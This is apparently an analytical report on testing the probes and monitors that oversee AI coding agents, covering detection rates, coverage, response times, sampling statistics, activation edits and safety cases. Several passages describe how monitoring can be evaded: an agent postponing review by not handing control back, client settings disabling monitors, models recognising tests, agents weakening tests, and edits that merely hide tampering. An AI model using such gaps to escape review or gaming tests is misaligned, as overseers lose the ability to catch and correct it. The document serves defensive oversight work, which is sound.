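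The work of Kramár and colleagues also suggests testing the exact probe that will be used. They found that probes with the same design and training data varied a good deal in performance depending on their random starting values, especially the more complex probes. They trained many and kept the best. This is sensible engineering, but the best score usually owes something to luck, so it overstates how well the probe works. The overseer needs fresh data to find out by how much.

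Behaviour can differ between tests and real use. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", which seems to mean reasoning about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models, but it overestimated how often each would ignore a warning in production.

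Similarly, a test may well rank two probes correctly and still give the wrong detection rate for both. Such a test is enough for choosing between probes, but not for deciding whether an agent can do without approvals.

When the developer updates the model, the overseer has to repeat these tests before the new version goes into service. An OpenAI method could help. It has different models continue a fixed set of production conversations from the same point, while another language model simulates the tools' responses. The overseer could run an old probe on the new model's continuations and have people check a sample of its scores. The simulated responses sometimes contain inconsistencies that reveal the setting is artificial, so a good result would still need to be confirmed in live use.

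### Added value over text monitoring

A probe can pass all of these tests and add almost nothing to what a text monitor already catches. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 known cases and a probe catches 70. If the text monitor also catches 68 of the probe's 70, adding the probe raises the total to 82. If it catches only 55 of them, the total rises to 95. The probe's detection rate is 70% either way, so the overseer has to check which of the probe's cases the text monitor misses.

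A comparison between a text monitor alone and a text monitor with a probe should allow both the same number of false alarms. Adding a probe adds false alarms, and the text monitor alone might also catch more if it were allowed that many. The comparison should also test several prompts for the text monitor. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their language model classifier, found no significant improvement and kept the original, which makes their comparison more convincing.

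A probe can also be worth having because it saves money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. A probe that halved this extra computation would be valuable even if it found no new cases. But the saving comes from not reviewing what the probe scores as harmless, so the overseer would be relying on the probe.

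### Coverage

A detection rate applies only to the activity that the monitor examines. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor skipped the points at which Codex replaces a long history with a shorter one.

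If a monitor examines 90% of the traffic and catches 90% of the misconduct in it, it catches 81% of all misconduct. This assumes that misconduct is spread evenly across the traffic, which may not be true if an agent can influence what the monitor examines. METR and Redwood found that the monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone the review indefinitely. Two settings that the client's software could send with a request also switched off the monitoring of new agents, and better probes would have fixed neither problem.

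OpenAI says it has corrected most of the weaknesses and is still working on one fix. METR originally reported that all of them were fixed, then amended its notice on 29 October. Some limits on coverage are deliberate. For external use of its most capable models, OpenAI monitors requests that include tools if they arrive through its Responses API, but not if they arrive through the alternative Chat Completions interface.

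### Time to alarm and time to harm

The overseer also has to compare two lengths of time. One runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment the agent stops, and the other from the same sign to the harm:

$$t_{\text{alarm}}+t_{\text{decision}}+t_{\text{stop}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

OpenAI's targets give a rough idea of the left side. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Responders should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. The command acts on the servers that run the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own off switch.

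If each step takes as long as these targets allow, stopping an agent takes about an hour, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. An hour would have been soon enough in the Hugging Face attack, but it is much too slow to protect a test file. The overseer should measure the slowest responses as well as the typical one, because the median could be 15 minutes even if one alarm in ten went unanswered until after the weekend.

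### Ten harmful steps in ten million

When misconduct is rare, most alarms can be false even if the detection rate is good. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million steps in a month and 10 of them are harmful. A probe that detects 90% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A second monitor then checks the alarms and passes on 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones.

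| After | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Review time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% | About 2,500 hours |
| The second stage | About 8.6 | About 100 | About 8% | About 27 hours |

The second stage reduces an impossible amount of reviewing to a few days' work for one person, and discards fewer than 0.5 real cases on average. As in any cascade, it can't recover the harmful step that the probe missed.

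In reality, nobody would know that there were ten harmful steps. The company would find eight or nine among its alarms and wonder how many others there were. To find out, it could review a random 5% of the steps that the probe didn't flag, or about 500,000. Say the review is perfect and finds nothing. If the probe had missed $M$ harmful steps, the chance that none of them ended up in the sample would be

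$$0.95^M$$

The chance that the reviews find no misses is 5.1% if there were 58 and 4.8% if there were 59. At 95% confidence, the company can therefore rule out 59 or more misses, but not 58 or fewer. Gao's minimum of 59 harmless tasks for setting a threshold comes from the same arithmetic. If the probe caught 9 harmful steps and missed 58, its detection rate would be 13%, and half a million perfect reviews couldn't distinguish it from a probe that catches 90%.

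To rule out ten or more misses, the company would have to review about 26% of the unflagged steps. These percentages don't depend on the total number of steps, so a company with more traffic would have to review more steps to learn as much. A small random sample will usually reveal a common failure, but showing that a rare one is absent takes a much larger sample.

Concentrating on steps that can do damage would help. If only 2% of steps, or 200,000, delete files, use credentials or contact other machines, the company could review all of them for less than half the effort of the random sample. It would still need a small random sample of the other steps, in case its list of dangerous actions is incomplete.

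### When errors go together

Both results are optimistic because they assume that errors are independent. The second monitor may well flag the same harmless steps as the probe, such as writing a fake server for a legitimate test. If it sends reviewers 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, they will have 1,000 to check instead of 100.

The harmful steps may also resemble one another. A detection rate of 90% could mean that the probe always detects nine equally common kinds of sabotage and never detects the tenth. If the ten harmful steps in an agent's plan are all of the same kind, the probe catches either all ten or none. It still catches nine on average, but the chance that it misses all ten is one in ten, compared with one in ten billion if the errors were independent. For an overseer who mainly wants to prevent a disaster, the chance of missing every step matters more than the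 average.

The calculation for the random sample depends heavily on the reviewer recognising every missed case in it. OpenAI sends its own sample to a language model, which will make mistakes. If the reviewer recognises only half of the missed cases, the company can rule out only 119 or more misses, rather than 59 or more. If it recognises one in ten, the limit rises to 598. If it has exactly the same blind spot as the probe, it could read all 10 million steps without the company learning anything about the misses.

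What the company samples also matters. If it reviews 5% of whole sessions, and all 59 misses occurred in three sessions, there is an 86% chance that the sample includes none of the misses.

The company can measure a reviewer's mistakes by secretly adding known cases to the sample and counting how many the reviewer flags. This has the same weakness as any test with artificial cases, but it would reveal a reviewer that passes everything. Shared blind spots are harder to find, and the best way to look for them is to use a different kind of evidence, such as network logs or a comparison of files before and after the task.

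### Tests for an edit

An edit needs additional tests, because it changes what the agent does next. Take one that should stop the coding agent from weakening tests.

The overseer should first measure how often the agent tampers at several strengths of the edit, including zero. If the effect is real, it should grow with strength over some range, and random vectors of the same length shouldn't reproduce it. If tampering falls at only one of twenty strengths, the drop may be due to chance. These measurements also show how close the chosen strength is to the point where the output becomes incoherent. Zavattari and colleagues' most effective edits, for example, were already outside the model's normal range.

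Checking that an edit has changed nothing else takes a lot of data. Suppose the agent normally fixes 80% of bugs and the edit reduces this to 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the overseer would need to test the agent on about 6,500 bugs with the edit and another 6,500 without it. Testing both versions on the same bugs would reduce the number needed. The 12 questions that Zavattari and colleagues used can reveal only severe damage.

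Behaviours such as refusing harmful requests and asking before an irreversible action should each have their own test, because even a small change in them would be serious.

The tests also have to last as long as the job. An edit that works for ten steps could fade as the context fills with other text, or grow stronger as the agent reads text it wrote under the edit. The overseer should measure tampering and ordinary performance at intervals through a long task, including after the harness has shortened the history.

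To test whether the edit is reversible, the overseer can run the same tasks without the edit, with the edit throughout, and with the edit for the first 50 steps only. If the agents in the last group soon behave like unedited agents, switching the edit off is enough to undo its effects. Otherwise the overseer will need saved copies of the files and the agent's state from before the edit.

Finally, the overseer has to confirm the result with something other than the probe that triggered the edit. Suppose the probe flagged 8% of steps before the edit and flags 1% afterwards, but a comparison of the test files shows that tampering fell only from 8% to 6%. The edit has mostly hidden the problem from the probe. A file comparison is a good check because the edit can't alter it directly. Deception has no equivalent check. A second probe, trained on other examples at another layer, helps somewhat,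 but the edit may change its reading too.

### Safety cases

These results have to support a decision, and engineers in other fields have a standard way to argue for one, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to companies that develop the most advanced models, which would explain why they think their systems are safe enough. It excludes companies that only build products on those models, so a small firm that sells a coding agent built on one wouldn't need a safety case.

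A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the coding agent, the main claim might be that it can safely delete files without approval in projects that have hourly backups. To support this, the overseer would have to show that:

- the probe examines every deletion before it runs
- it flags at least a stated share of harmful deletions in projects like these
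- the harness holds a flagged command until someone has decided about it
- the agent can't alter the backups, and restoring a file from them works

Writing the argument out like this may show that it depends mainly on the backups, which are much easier to test than a probe. The overseer could then treat the probe as an extra alarm and demand less of it.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that the first step in a safety case is to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks. For example, a safety case for OpenAI's monitoring that covered only the monitor would have overlooked the client settings that switched it off.

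Engineers then describe the conditions in which the system will operate, and their argument usually covers its intended use rather than deliberate abuse. But it's hard to list the conditions that a general-purpose agent will meet, and an argument about intended use doesn't cover the possibility that the agent itself is an adversary that might try to evade its monitor.

### OpenAI's September proposal

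On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation, ideally as good as a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

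The technical guidelines call for a live monitoring system with a high detection rate (recall), and for alerts that reach someone on duty and can pause a run before it causes harm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that developers should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. They should also track how often models recognise tests, and block a run if this exceeds a set limit. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide it.

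Under the guidelines reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to generate or grade training data for another model.

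The proposal covers reinforcement learning only, so it doesn't say when a deployed agent should get more autonomy. Nobody could check its requirement of high recall without a number, the kinds of misconduct that number applies to, and how many independent cases support it. But vetoes and records that nobody can overwrite would help regardless of which tools a developer uses. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers.

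Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, doubts that safety cases can hold back dangerous models. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He therefore expects reviewers, under heavy pressure to let development continue, to rely on unprincipled judgements, and companies to carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. He also objects that a rule that only blocks deployment may take effect too late.

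OpenAI's proposal partly answers the objection about timing, because it applies during training. The other objection is harder to answer. If a model could break out of its sandbox and hide its reasoning, the overseer would have to estimate how often the monitors miss misconduct that nobody has seen, and the random-sample calculation shows how little the overseer could conclude. Westover's argument is weaker for narrow decisions. An overseer doesn't have to show that a model is safe in general to make a good case for letting an agent delete files that have reliable backups.

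### What developers have published

The most complete evidence concerns misuse by users. Google and Anthropic have both published miss rates or false alarm rates for their probes on several kinds of traffic. Kramár and colleagues leave probing the model's own output to future work.

OpenAI has described how its system for detecting misconduct by agents works and how quickly it responded to two incidents, but not what share of real cases it detects. The replay of the Hugging Face attack shows how long the system took to raise an alarm in one case, and OpenAI already knew how that attack had unfolded. Nobody outside the company has published a replication of this test.

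Outsiders have tested parts of these systems. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before the company expanded it. OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from their summary. At Anthropic, METR found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

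These exercises are valuable, but they are mostly designed to find weaknesses, which doesn't show how often a monitor misses something in ordinary use. To measure that, outsiders would have to run the probe on labelled cases that the developer hasn't seen. Repeating published work can also be very useful, as when Cooney and colleagues corrected another team's threshold.

No formal standard sets out what developers have to show. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute plans to help develop best practice that could later inform technical standards, but doesn't intend to impose requirements. For now, overseers will have to set their own standards. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the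 next.

The table lists the suggested evidence an overseer should have before each use of these tools. Each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it, except that the tests of edits apply only where the overseer edits activations.

| Use of the tool | What happens if the tool fails | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alarm, with every other safeguard kept | The overseer is no worse off, apart from time lost to false alarms | It flags some known real cases, and people can handle the false alarms |
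| First stage that decides what a reviewer reads | Missed cases go unreviewed | Detection rates for each kind of misconduct, including kinds left out of training; measured coverage; random samples and planted cases; a new test after every model update |
| Automatic pause | Harm continues, or harmless work stops | False alarm rate over whole tasks; total time to stop shorter than the time to harm; proof that the agent can stop safely |
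| Live edit to correct a minor fault | The agent's work gets worse, perhaps unnoticed | Effect at several strengths compared with random vectors; large tests of other abilities; full-length tasks; a tested way to undo the edit; confirmation without the original probe |
| More autonomy, such as deletions without approval | Harm that people would have stopped now happens | A detection rate reliably above that of the people it replaces, on independent and realistic cases; a repeat of the tests by outsiders; backups or a sandbox that limit the damage |
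| Main safeguard against serious harm | Serious harm, possibly with no warning | Many independent natural cases; attacks by outsiders who know how the tool works; evidence that training hasn't taught the model to evade it; a safety case whose reviewers can refuse |
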